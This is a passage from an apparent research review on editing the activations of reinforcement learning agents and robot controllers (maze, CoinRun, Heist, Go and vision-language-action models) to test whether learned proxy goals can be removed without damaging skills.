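In their CoinRun experiments, Hilton and colleagues avoided this last problem by removing a reinforcement learning agent's responses to particular hazards without changing its goal. The agent kept running to the right after each edit. To measure the effect of complete removal, the researchers also made the buzzsaws invisible. The buzzsaw edit increased buzzsaw failures by 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did.

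Their edit for enemies moving left was less precise because it also increased failures caused by enemies moving right. That makes sense if the network uses some of the same features to detect both. An edit that is quite selective between buzzsaws and enemies can still be poor at separating two kinds of enemy, so the neutral tasks in an entanglement test should include skills that closely resemble the target.

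Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, ablated parts of an agent that played Go on a 7×7 board. He sorted the network's activations into 64 clusters, which he calls concepts, and gave the agent's policy only the number of the current concept. To ablate a concept, he made the agent play a random legal move whenever that concept came up. Ablating a concept that covered 15.4% of positions cut the agent's win rate from 100% to 51.8%, while ablating the most common concept, which covered 33.0%, cut it only to 90.6%. This suggests that how often a network uses a concept is a poor guide to how much its performance depends on that concept.

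These results show little about whether goals and skills are separate, since a random move disrupts both. Win rate is also a weak measure of skill here. In another of Pravetz's experiments, a faulty transfer between two agents produced a policy that chose the same action in every position, yet it beat the same opponent in 97.2% of games. An edit could therefore destroy nearly all of an agent's skill at Go without lowering its win rate.

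### Ablation in robot controllers

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the largest set of ablations in acting systems, with more than 420,000 episodes, almost all in simulation. It studies five vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The models learned by imitating demonstrations, without reward. They can still acquire unintended habits, such as reaching for where an object used to be, but these habits come from copying and might be stored differently from a goal that an agent learned by trial and error.

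One test used projection on a model called π0.5. Linear probes could predict the robot's movements from the model's activations, explaining 97–98% of their variance. When the researchers projected out the probes' directions, the robot failed at its tasks, and they concluded that the network relies on the information in those directions. This is plausible, but the paper gives no failure rate and no comparison with removing random directions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure was specific to the probes' directions. The test also doesn't show whether the robot's goals are separate from its skills, because the probes predicted movements rather than goals, and a robot that has lost the information it needs to move will fail either way.

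A second test compared two sets of sparse autoencoder features in the same model. The concept features were more active in tasks that involved a particular object or type of action, such as a bowl or opening something. The action-correlated features followed the details of the robot's movements. On tasks that involved picking up various objects, ablating the concept features left the success rate at 93%, while ablating the action-correlated features lowered it by 14 percentage points.

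The robot can succeed only by moving the correct object, so a 93% success rate means that it was still pursuing the right goal. In terms of the earlier test, ΔP and ΔC were both close to zero. Either the robot didn't depend on those concept features or it had the same information elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that its goal could be cleanly separated from its skills.

In a more relevant experiment, Grant and colleagues identified the 20 of π0.5's 1,024 activation dimensions in one layer that best distinguished between tasks. While the robot was doing one task, they replaced these 20 with values recorded during another. The robot completed its original task every time for three pairs of tasks and 67% of the time for a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 reduced success to zero in four of five pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that the layer represents the goal separately from the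 movements. However, replacing 15 dimensions that carried information about movement gave a similar result, so the test may show only that the robot can tolerate changes to about 2% of a layer.

In GR00T N1.5, another of the five models, the effect depended on when features were ablated. Ablating them throughout an episode lowered success by 30.5 percentage points on average, and ablating them only in the early part lowered it by 29.7. The same ablations in the middle or late part lowered it by about 14 points. Early mistakes may have left the robot in positions from which it couldn't recover. Or its course of action may have been largely set at the start, so that it depended less on the features afterwards.

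### Abnormal activations

An edit can ruin an agent's performance just by giving later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. In a control experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in two layers of π0.5 with random vectors of realistic length. Success fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to zero on another. Because random vectors contain neither, a drop this large is not by itself evidence that an edit has removed a goal or a skill.

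Abnormal activations don't always produce incoherent behaviour. When the researchers used activations recorded during a different task, these were also far from normal for the current one. In one layer, their average distance from the centre of the normal activations, adjusted for the usual spread in each direction, was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations. Yet the robot's movements followed the other task in 99.6% of episodes. With random vectors, they leaned towards the other task about as often as expected by chance. It therefore helps to record what an agent does after an edit, as well as whether it fails, because heading steadily for a new place suggests a change of target, while flailing suggests general damage.

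Inserting a sparse autoencoder can also damage the agent's performance. In an older model, OpenVLA, the researchers passed the activations through an autoencoder without ablating anything. The autoencoder reproduced 87–96% of the activations' variance, but the robot's success rate still fell to zero at every layer except the last. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a list of discrete options, and small errors were enough to change the choice. When an experiment ablates features through an autoencoder, the right baseline is the agent with the autoencoder inserted and every feature left on. Alternatively, one can add only the change caused by ablating the feature to the original activations, as Grant and colleagues did.

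### Backup circuits

A network may also have more than one way of doing the same thing. Suppose it has two coin detectors with outputs p and q, and later layers use whichever output is larger. When a coin is visible, both outputs are 1. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, because the other is still 1. Ablating the detectors one at a time would therefore suggest that the network uses neither, even though ablating both together has an effect.

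If such a backup exists for the proxy goal, ΔP will be too small and a researcher may decide that the edit missed the proxy goal. If it exists for a skill, ΔC will be too small and the edit will look more selective than it is. The backup may also work worse than the original in levels the researcher didn't test.

In the five robot controllers, ablating a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues regard this as consistent with each concept being spread over several features. It is also consistent with many of the features having no role in those tasks, and ablating features in groups would help distinguish the two explanations. INLP partly deals with backups, because each round searches for whatever still predicts the label. But each round also removes another dimension, which increases the risk of damaging a skill.

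### Controls for a removal test

Repeating the edit with random directions and comparing the results can reveal some of these problems. In Razdan and Balamurugan's experiment, removing one random dimension left the classifiers' accuracy at 89.3%, and removing 20 lowered it only to 89.1%. The drops caused by LEACE and INLP were therefore due to the particular directions they removed. The comparison covered only the activations, as no model generated text after the erasure.

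A control that matches only the number of dimensions removed is rather weak. In a large layer, a goal direction may account for much more of the variation in the activations than a random direction usually does, so removing it could do more harm just because it is a bigger change. A stricter control would remove random directions that change the activations by the same amount, or directions that explain as much variance but are unrelated to the goal.

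When an edit has several components, each needs its own control. Razdan and Balamurugan also studied a steering method that changes how far activations lie from the average for a trait, using a fitted matrix and an overall change of scale. They removed only the matrix and compared the text that language models produced with and without it. The texts differed in 285 of 480 pairs, but the researchers could not establish that the matrix changed how strongly the trait appeared in any of the 12 combinations of model and trait. Someone who compared the full method only with the unedited model could easily have given the matrix undeserved credit.

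Kumar and colleagues propose applying the eraser to a network that never used the concept, a check that would transfer well to agents. For CoinRun, one could train a second agent on levels with randomly placed coins, confirm that it goes for the coin, and erase the end wall from its activations in the same way as for the original agent. If the second agent starts falling into pits, the eraser is damaging skills that were never tied to the proxy goal, so a similar loss in the original agent would not be good evidence of entanglement.

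## What happened when a maze agent's goals were edited?

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze-solving networks. Each one controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a random maze and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, anywhere in the top-right 2×2 region for the second, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues took the fifth network, trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, and tried to change its goals by editing its activations.

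When the cheese is not in the top-right corner of the maze, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. If an edit stops it from going to one of them, its route to the other shows whether it can still solve mazes. The edits were much better at removing the cheese goal and keeping the corner goal than the reverse, although the corner is the proxy goal that designers would want to remove.

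### Two pulls

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At every step it receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner therefore separate at no more than one square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

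To find out what the agent's choice depends on, they ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the 5×5 training region. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum of features, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Three distances proved to be stable predictors:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
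- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps through the maze
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The longer each distance was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese. Together, the distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of them, so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors.

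The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Dropping it reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. This is odd for an agent whose only goal is cheese, because the effort of reaching the cheese depends on the number of steps to it, not its distance from the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese should also be irrelevant, since the agent can't walk through walls. However, this distance is closely correlated with the number of steps (0.886), and Mini and colleagues are less confident that it has an effect of its own. The effect of distance to the corner was more robust, with the same sign in all 13 networks they compared, including one trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares.

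Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each in particular contexts. The regression alone can't establish this, because a single rule that trades off distances could produce the same statistics. "Cheese or corner" is also a simplification, since in some mazes the agent goes to neither and settles in a dead end well below the corner.

The pull toward the corner could just be a habit of moving up and right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on a network from the same family. When they removed the cheese from a maze, the network gave "up" a probability of over 80%, which fits a simple habit. They then drew a maze in which the agent could either go up or take the route to the corner, which began with a move to the left. The network gave "left" a probability of 96%. One hand-drawn maze is weak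 evidence, but it suggests that the network finds a route to the corner. If so, the agent uses its maze-solving skill to pursue the proxy goal as well as the cheese.

The way Langosco and colleagues trained the networks makes it less surprising that this one is drawn to both the corner and the cheese. If the cheese is always on the same square, an agent can earn every reward without detecting it. Turner, who supervised the editing project, reports that the network trained this way never goes out of its way for cheese. If the cheese can be anywhere in a 5×5 region at the corner, heading for the corner brings the agent close, but it still has to find the cheese over the last few steps. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that agents kept using the corner as a proxy even when it no longer perfectly predicted the reward. The agents stopped doing so only when the region was quite large.

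### Moving the target

The edits acted on the layer with the 11 cheese-tracking channels, about halfway through the network. Mini and colleagues studied channel 55 most closely, whose activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. When they moved the cheese in the image, the positive activations moved with it.

To check that the network used this information, they ran it on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' values with those recorded in another. If the channels affect the agent only through the cheese's location, values from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place shouldn't change its behavior. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

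We shouldn't expect the first figure to reach 100%, because the new location will often be along the same branch of the maze as the old one, or somewhere the agent would ignore cheese anyway. The second figure would be zero if the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's location, but Mini and colleagues accept that other aspects of the maze also weakly influence behaviour through these channels.

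A further measurement gave less support. The researchers calculated the average change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and compared the cheese channels with 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Change with cheese in the same place | Change with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

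As expected, the location of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But more than two thirds of those channels' effect remained even when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. The average also includes many squares where the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction, which probably dilutes the effect of moving the cheese.

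Editing a single activation had a more striking effect, often sending the agent to a location the researchers had chosen. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The other ten channels still marked the real cheese, but the conflicting signals did not leave the agent lost, so its ability to find paths evidently survived the edit.

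To measure how far this control extended, the researchers removed the cheese and tried to steer the agent to every square in turn. For a target t steps away, they calculated

P = [π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(aₜ)]^(1/t)

where π(aᵢ) is the probability that the edited network gives to the correct move at step i of the direct route. P is a typical probability per step, so it can look high even when a flawless run is very unlikely. If every step had a probability of 0.65, the agent would complete a 20-step route without a wrong move about once in 5,000 attempts, though it could still arrive after correcting some mistakes.

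In 13×13 mazes, the average P was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. They infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. That is likely, but part of the gap might arise because a spike in one activation poorly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

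Control also weakened as the target moved away from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner. When the researchers filled the 11 channels with values from mazes that had cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. The agent therefore tends to favor the corner over a target far from it, whether that target is artificial or real cheese.

### Subtracting the cheese

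Mini and colleagues next tried to make the agent ignore the cheese. They ran the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse on its starting square, and took the difference between the activations h at the halfway layer:

cheese vector = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

They then subtracted this vector at every step of the game. On the starting square, this trivially gives the exact activations of a maze without cheese. But the activations change as the mouse moves while the vector stays the same, so, as Turner points out, the subtraction is not guaranteed to give that result on other squares.

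Even so, the edit lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. The probability of turning towards the corner rose substantially, while other actions, such as standing still or going back, stayed about as rare as before. Adding random numbers of similar size to the same layer made the agent's movements incoherent, so the result was not just a side effect of disturbing the network. On the two-measurement test, ΔP for cheese-seeking was large and the agent could still navigate to the corner. However, these figures cover only the choice at one square, and a full test would also compare how often the agent completed its route.

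This edit comes close to cleanly removing a goal, but the goal it removes is the intended one. It is also doubtful that the edit removes anything as general as a goal. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as erasing the cheese from the picture, but in a third it did not. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another maze with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, its effect shouldn't depend on where the cheese was.

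Adding the vector had no effect on the agent's choices, although it should also have made the agent keener on cheese. This makes sense if the vector represents cheese at a certain place, because the network has already detected the cheese there. Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector mostly stops the agent from detecting cheese at that place. The experimenters would have to compute a new vector whenever the cheese moved more than a couple of squares.

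The method also worked on other networks. Before trying it on the other 14, Turner gave an 80% chance that it would visibly work on at least seven. Judging by maps of the agent's preferred moves, he found that it worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2×2 network and less clean for the 14×14 one. The 6×6 network differed in that adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in the maze he showed.

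Setting channel 55 to zero had a much weaker effect. Across dozens of mazes, the agent sought the cheese slightly less strongly, and nothing else visibly changed. This is expected, since at least ten other channels were available as backups.

Information about the cheese may be just as widespread in other maze agents. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained linear probes on a different network to detect cheese at one position. The probes' F1 score, which penalizes both missed detections and false alarms, was at least 99.88% at the output of every residual block, the units that make up most of the network's convolutional part. But the probes only had to distinguish mazes with cheese at that position from mazes with no cheese, so they could have succeeded without detecting where the cheese was.

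### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a desire?

*Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects the posts in which the team first described the work. A reader of one post challenged the claim that the cheese-tracking channels represent a goal. He asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it could simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when someone moves the cheese, as a belief about the cheese's location should, whereas a desire for cheese should stay the same.

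One reply from the team rejected a sharp distinction between the agent's motivation and its belief about where the cheese is. On this view, a motivation is whatever part of the network's computation attracts the agent to a target that moves with the cheese, so changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would be one way of changing the motivation. Any motivation must be made of simple operations that don't look motivational by themselves, so it isn't surprising that one component looks like a record of a location.

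The reader agreed that motivations must break down in this way, but he saw a practical difference between editing beliefs and editing values. Editing beliefs may work in a small maze, where the target's location largely determines what the agent does. It won't reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans, because there may be no dependable link between a particular false belief and a general type of behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. Editing the parts that encode values, if an agent has any, might provide that control. The team member accepted this and said he was mainly interested in understanding how learned motivations are structured.

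Another reply offered some evidence for the motivational reading. Different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, edits to channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze, while edits to channel 55 worked more widely. These differences would be unnecessary if the channels only recorded the cheese's location. But they could also come from how later layers use several records of the same location, and the team had not worked out what the later layers do with these channels.

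The cheese vector experiments favour the reading that the vector encodes a belief about where the cheese is, rather than a goal of reaching it, since subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. But this agent never had any reason to separate the two. During training, the cheese's location was useful only for approaching it, so a signal meaning "cheese here" would have had the same effect as one meaning "go here". Telling them apart would require an agent that sometimes approaches an object and sometimes avoids or ignores it, as the key-collecting agent does with its keys.

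The agent could still solve mazes after the team changed or removed the signal, whether the signal represented a goal or a belief. The distinction therefore matters less for entanglement than for whether "goal" is the right label. But if the signal was a belief, the team did not find a general preference for cheese and switch it off.

### Strengthening the corner pull

The corner is harder to edit in this way because there is no version of the maze without one. Turner and his colleagues had noticed that the agent was more strongly attracted to the top right when a path led all the way to the extreme corner of the picture. (Smaller mazes have a border of solid wall, so their own top-right corner lies further in.) They opened such a path and again took the difference in activations, with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese unchanged:

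top-right vector = h(maze with a path to the extreme corner) − h(original maze)

Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. In mazes where it had previously stopped in a dead end short of the corner, it now reached it. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, and did not lower the probability of heading for the corner across 100 mazes. Turner had no explanation for this. The team could therefore use the vector to strengthen the proxy goal, but not to weaken it as a designer would want.

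Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it. If that were the whole explanation, subtracting the vector should lower the priority. A simpler possibility is that the vector represents the presence of an open path to the extreme corner. In a maze without such a path, subtracting the vector would have nothing to remove. This would match the result for the cheese vector, where adding something already present made no difference.

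If so, the failed subtraction is poor evidence that the corner pull is entangled with anything. The two mazes used to compute the vector both had a top-right region that attracted the agent, so the difference between their activations may contain little of the pull. A better test would compare activations with and without the pull, for example from mazes in which the agent chooses the corner and similar mazes in which it chooses the cheese. It could then project out the difference instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

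Other results suggest that the corner signal is fairly independent of the details of a maze. A top-right vector from one maze often worked in another with different walls, although vectors from small mazes could send the agent on strange routes through large ones, for example towards the centre. Turner was puzzled that the transfer worked, because he would have expected information about wanting to reach the corner to be highly entangled with information about the walls.

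The team also added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, and the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Both edits push in a similar direction, but they could easily have interfered with each other and made the agent's movements incoherent. In one maze, Turner got roughly reasonable behaviour with up to 10 times the top-right vector, but 20 times made the action probabilities meaningless.

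### Channels that push in one direction

If the agent's pull toward the corner has no obvious source to delete, one can work backwards from the agent's actions. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that turn activations into action probabilities. The student built two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations differed greatly between the two mazes.

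Channel 121 stood out when the author added up its activations for each of eight pictures, made up of both mazes and their rotations. The total was above 35 in the two pictures where the cheese lay upwards and no higher than 10.4 in the other six. In random mazes with the cheese in the training region, a total above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up.

When the cheese was elsewhere, this was no longer true. In 1,000 large mazes where the agent was on a decision square and channel 121's total was above 30, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually led to the corner instead of the cheese. In every maze, going up led to the corner, the cheese or both. The channel therefore still pointed along a sensible route, but usually to the wrong destination. The further the cheese was from the corner, the less often the channel pointed to the cheese, which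 agrees with the earlier regression on distances.

Channel 73 behaves almost identically for moves to the right. The next table gives the percentage of mazes with each outcome for decision squares where the channel's total was above 30.

| Position of the cheese | Agent goes right, to the cheese | Agent goes right, to the corner | Agent doesn't go right, although the corner is that way |
|---|---|---|---|
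| In the training region | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 2 |

The agent went right equally often in both cases, so the later layers evidently respond to the channel in the same way wherever the cheese is. The difference is where the channel points. The comparison isn't perfect, because decision squares in training-like mazes tend to be closer to the cheese, and the author did not control for this. The 2% in the top row are cases where the channel pointed to the corner but the agent went to the cheese, so other channels must have outweighed it.

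The author proposes that many such components each push for an action and that the last layers add up the pushes. The agent then goes to the cheese if the total push along that route is greater, and to the corner otherwise. The author agreed with a commenter that this is basically a shard theory picture, in which several learned influences become active in different contexts and combine into a decision.

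To check that channel 121 causes upward moves, the agent was run through full games with the channel set to zero. The mazes were 15×15, with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a push upwards would often be harmful. Over 1,000 mazes, the agent's success rate at finding the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of mazes only the edited agent found the cheese, and in 3.5% only the original did. Zero is a reasonable replacement value because the channel's activations are often close to zero.

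This is the only edit described here that made the agent better at its intended task by weakening the proxy. It also seems to have left the agent with some ability to move up. The mouse starts on the same row as the cheese, at the bottom of the maze, so any route that leaves that row needs as many moves up as down. An agent that couldn't move up would fail in most of these mazes. The edited agent presumably relied on other channels, and the author's list of ten direction channels includes three more that seem to push upwards at least some of the time.

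But the post does not report how zeroing channel 121 affects the agent in training-like mazes, where the cheese is at the top right and the agent needs to go far up. Without that measurement, we can't tell how entangled the proxy goal is with competence. The channel pushes the agent towards the cheese when the cheese is in its usual place and often towards the corner when it isn't, so removing the channel should weaken both behaviours. Most of that damage doesn't show in mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, because a weaker push upwards helps the agent there. The rise from 40% to 52% could therefore come from cleanly removing part of the proxy or from a general loss of upward movement that happened to help.

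In another test, the author zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes. This changed the agent's action probabilities a great deal, but in the maze shown it would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The author takes this to mean only that the information is spread over many channels, and warns that zero is a poor replacement for some of them, such as channel 7, which normally has values between about 20 and 55.

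The design of the mazes may also partly explain why the direction channels are so clear. The maze generator always puts corridors and walls on certain squares of the grid, so on many squares the agent can move only up or down, or only left or right. The author wonders whether an agent trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "go up" channel. A version of the task rebuilt by Abdel Sadek and colleagues would be a good way to test this. Its mazes have a fixed size and randomly placed blocks, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.

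### Why was the cheese easier to remove?

None of these studies explains why cheese-seeking was so much easier to remove than corner-seeking, but together they suggest a reason. The cheese is a small object in the picture, and the network registers its location in channels that do little else. Deleting that signal is much like deleting the cheese, and the agent can still find a route to somewhere else. The corner is not an object, and the agent's preference for it shows up in channels such as 121 and 73, which also steer the agent to the cheese. A crude edit to these channels would therefore remove some of the agent's steering along with the proxy goal.

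This is an inference from an uneven comparison. The cheese edits changed the middle of the network, where the target's location is still distinct from the direction of the next move. The direction channels are at the end of the convolutional layers, where any goal would be mixed up with movement, so deleting the cheese there might be just as damaging. Adding the top-right vector also worked at the halfway layer, so something at that stage can influence the pull toward the corner, and Trim and Grayston's maze suggests that the network computes a route to the corner much as it does to the cheese. There could be a separate signal for the corner that nobody has yet isolated.

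A direct test would be to zero channels 121 and 73, separately and together, and count how often the agent still chose the corner at decision squares, then measure its success in training-like mazes. Even a large drop in success would need careful interpretation, because the pull toward the corner itself helps the agent get close to the cheese in such mazes. The test could also include mazes where the cheese is only a few steps from the agent, equally often in each direction. An edited agent that reached nearby cheese to its right and below it, but not above it, would have lost the ability to go up as well as its attraction to the corner.

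## Does training on many goals keep goals apart from skills?

The maze agent earned reward only for reaching cheese, so it had no need to store its destination separately from its path-finding skill. An agent that visits several kinds of target could use one path-finding skill for all of them, as long as it keeps track of which target comes next. The Heist agent has to keep track of its next target because it collects three keys in a fixed order before it can reach the gem.

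### Four targets in the same channels

The Heist researchers trained a network for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. It had 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze agent. Mini and colleagues found channels in the maze agent that tracked the cheese. The Heist network instead used the same channels for all its targets, with a different average activation for each target.

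The average changes because these channels also use strongly negative values to mark the places the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the values around that spot jump to nearly zero. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects in a level. Since the order of collection never varies, the agent's progress determines its next target.

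The researchers tested the uniform shift described earlier in a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm and no locks. The keys were useless there, and the agent could walk straight to the gem. Before the shift, it went to the blue key 93% of the time, pursuing a proxy goal that had been a necessary step in training. After the shift, it reached the green key in 94% of runs. At most 6% of runs ended without the agent reaching any object, so the shift barely harmed its navigation.

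The most successful edit only replaced one useless key with another as the agent's target. A designer would want the agent to go to the gem, which was much harder to achieve. Uniform shifts in the last convolutional layer produced gem-seeking in about 3% of runs. The best result was 50%, from shifting the first layer.

The shift doesn't change the differences between places on the map, which may be why the agent could still find its way. It is less clear why the target changes. If adding to the activations imitates a later stage of the game, subtracting 5.8 should imitate an earlier one, yet it sent the agent to the red key in 52% of runs, and the researchers are not sure why.

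In a second edit, the researchers used the map itself. They set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, though leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%. But because this edit acts on places rather than objects, one would have to know where the gem was to send the agent there.

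Shared channels alone therefore don't prove entanglement, but they rule out the simplest kind of removal, switching off a single channel, because no channel is used only for the blue key.

### Where the target turns into a direction

The full results from the researchers' linear probes show in more detail how the network gets from a target to a move. Fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones, and in them every output can depend on every input.

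| Layer | Target identified (%) | Direction identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| Convolutional 2a | 96.6 | 42.7 |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3 | 63.6 |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6 | 51.7 |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4 | 21.1 |

The loss of target information in the later layers fits the researchers' two-stage account. The evidence for a separate movement stage is weaker, because layer 3a already predicts the direction almost as well as any later layer does. The last row is odd because the network has to choose its move at about this point, which suggests that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. The first row also supports this caution, since several individual channels in that layer detected a particular object with over 90% accuracy, although the probe on the whole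 layer could not identify the current target.

The sparse autoencoders that the researchers used to check for crowding are small networks that learn to reproduce a layer's activations h through a larger set of units z. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps most units at zero. The units turned out to be no more specialized than the channels. When the researchers set a single unit to various values at one spot in the maze, the same unit could redirect the agent towards several different objects, depending on the value. The autoencoders had not lost anything important, because the agent played about as well with them inserted as without them.

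Sparse autoencoders can find more specific units in some other agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to an agent that must infer from feedback which bucket each shape belongs in, and reports individual units that match particular actions under particular rules. This makes the Heist result a little more informative, though the two networks and tasks are very different.

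Most of the values that redirected the Heist agent in the single-unit and single-channel tests were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These tests show what the later layers can respond to, which may not be how the agent normally chooses a target. The uniform shifts have the same weakness. Setting a region to zero is better evidence because zero is a normal value for these channels. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one small network, and the roles of individual channels changed during training. We also can't attribute the difference from the maze agent to the number of goals, because the two agents differ in game, size and training levels.

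### Many rewards without a goal signal

Training an agent on many goals doesn't always produce a signal for its current goal. The Craftax agent described earlier earned rewards for many different achievements, from gathering wood to fighting monsters. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes probes trained to predict its next achievement and the next item it would gather or craft. They were accurate, but so were probes that used only the agent's observation. For example, an agent with an empty inventory standing beside a tree will probably gather wood, which the observation is enough to predict. If the situation always determines what to do next, the network has little need to represent a goal as well.

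The transplanted weights suggest that goals and skills are mixed in this agent. The weights that changed most when the researcher retrained it to hunt zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar exploration and combat. If the weights encoded only which mob to hunt, so much overlap would have no obvious explanation. Yet transplanting the weights for two goals at once usually made the agent pursue both, so the sets were fairly modular even though each was tied to its own activity.

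### Agents that receive the goal as an input

Designers can also separate goals from skills by giving the agent its goal as an input. The policy of such a goal-conditioned agent is π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the current state s and goal g. Changing g should redirect the agent without any change to the network. Successor features apply a similar idea to value estimates by predicting what an agent will encounter separately from how much those encounters are worth.

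Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a trained agent responds when only part of this input changes. Their starting point was contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns to tell the goals that an agent went on to reach from other goals. In the process, the critic learns an encoder ψ that converts positions into points in an abstract space. The usual policy receives the goal as raw coordinates. Theirs receives a direction d and a distance r in the abstract space:

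v = ψ(goal) − ψ(current position)

r = ‖v‖ and d = v / r

In a puck-pushing task, the positions are the puck's, and the policy also receives the full state of the robot. The agent got the puck to its target in 35.9% of test cases. Reversing only d cut success to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck frequently. In a U-shaped maze, the same change cut a wheeled robot's success from 45.8% to 0.2%.

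The frequent contact suggests that the robot kept part of its skill, since it could still find and reach the puck. What it did next is harder to interpret because success means reaching the original target, so a robot that expertly pushed the puck the wrong way would score as badly as one that pushed it aimlessly. A fuller test would count how often the puck went in the new direction. This test is easier with a direction taken from another real goal, because a reversed direction in the abstract space may not correspond to anywhere the puck could go.

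Another of their experiments is better evidence that the agent uses its goal input sensibly. In a maze with a simpler robot, they replaced the final goal with a point halfway along the shortest route to it. The agent's action should stay much the same, and it did. The average cosine between the old and new actions was 0.789, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For points equally far away but off the route, the average was −0.072.

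The goal input in these agents also contains some of the skill. If the goal is just behind a wall, the raw coordinates point through the wall, but the encoder learned from actual journeys, so its distances partly reflect the route around it. In 2,336 cases where heading straight for the goal conflicted with the shortest route, moving to reduce the encoder's distance gave a correct first step 70.9% of the time. Replacing this input with something unrelated would therefore remove information about the walls as well as the destination.

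A goal input need not contain any of this. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, trained agents on fixed sets of recorded journeys and varied only how they described the goal. Their best description listed the exact shortest-path distances from K landmarks a₁ to a_K:

φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

At the other extreme, they gave each cell of the maze a list of random numbers, which identified the cell but contained no information about distance. They trained a separate set of agents with each kind of code. In a large maze, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded 31.9% of the time with random codes, 30.0% with exact distances and 32.2% with a learned approximation of the distances. These differences are well within the variation between training runs.

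These agents evidently used the goal input as little more than a label, so their knowledge of routes must have been elsewhere in the network. This separates goals from skills at the input, but it doesn't show that the network has one path-finding skill that works for any goal. It could have learned separately what to do for each label. If a cell never served as a goal in training, the agent presumably couldn't use a random code for it, but might still be able to use a list of distances.

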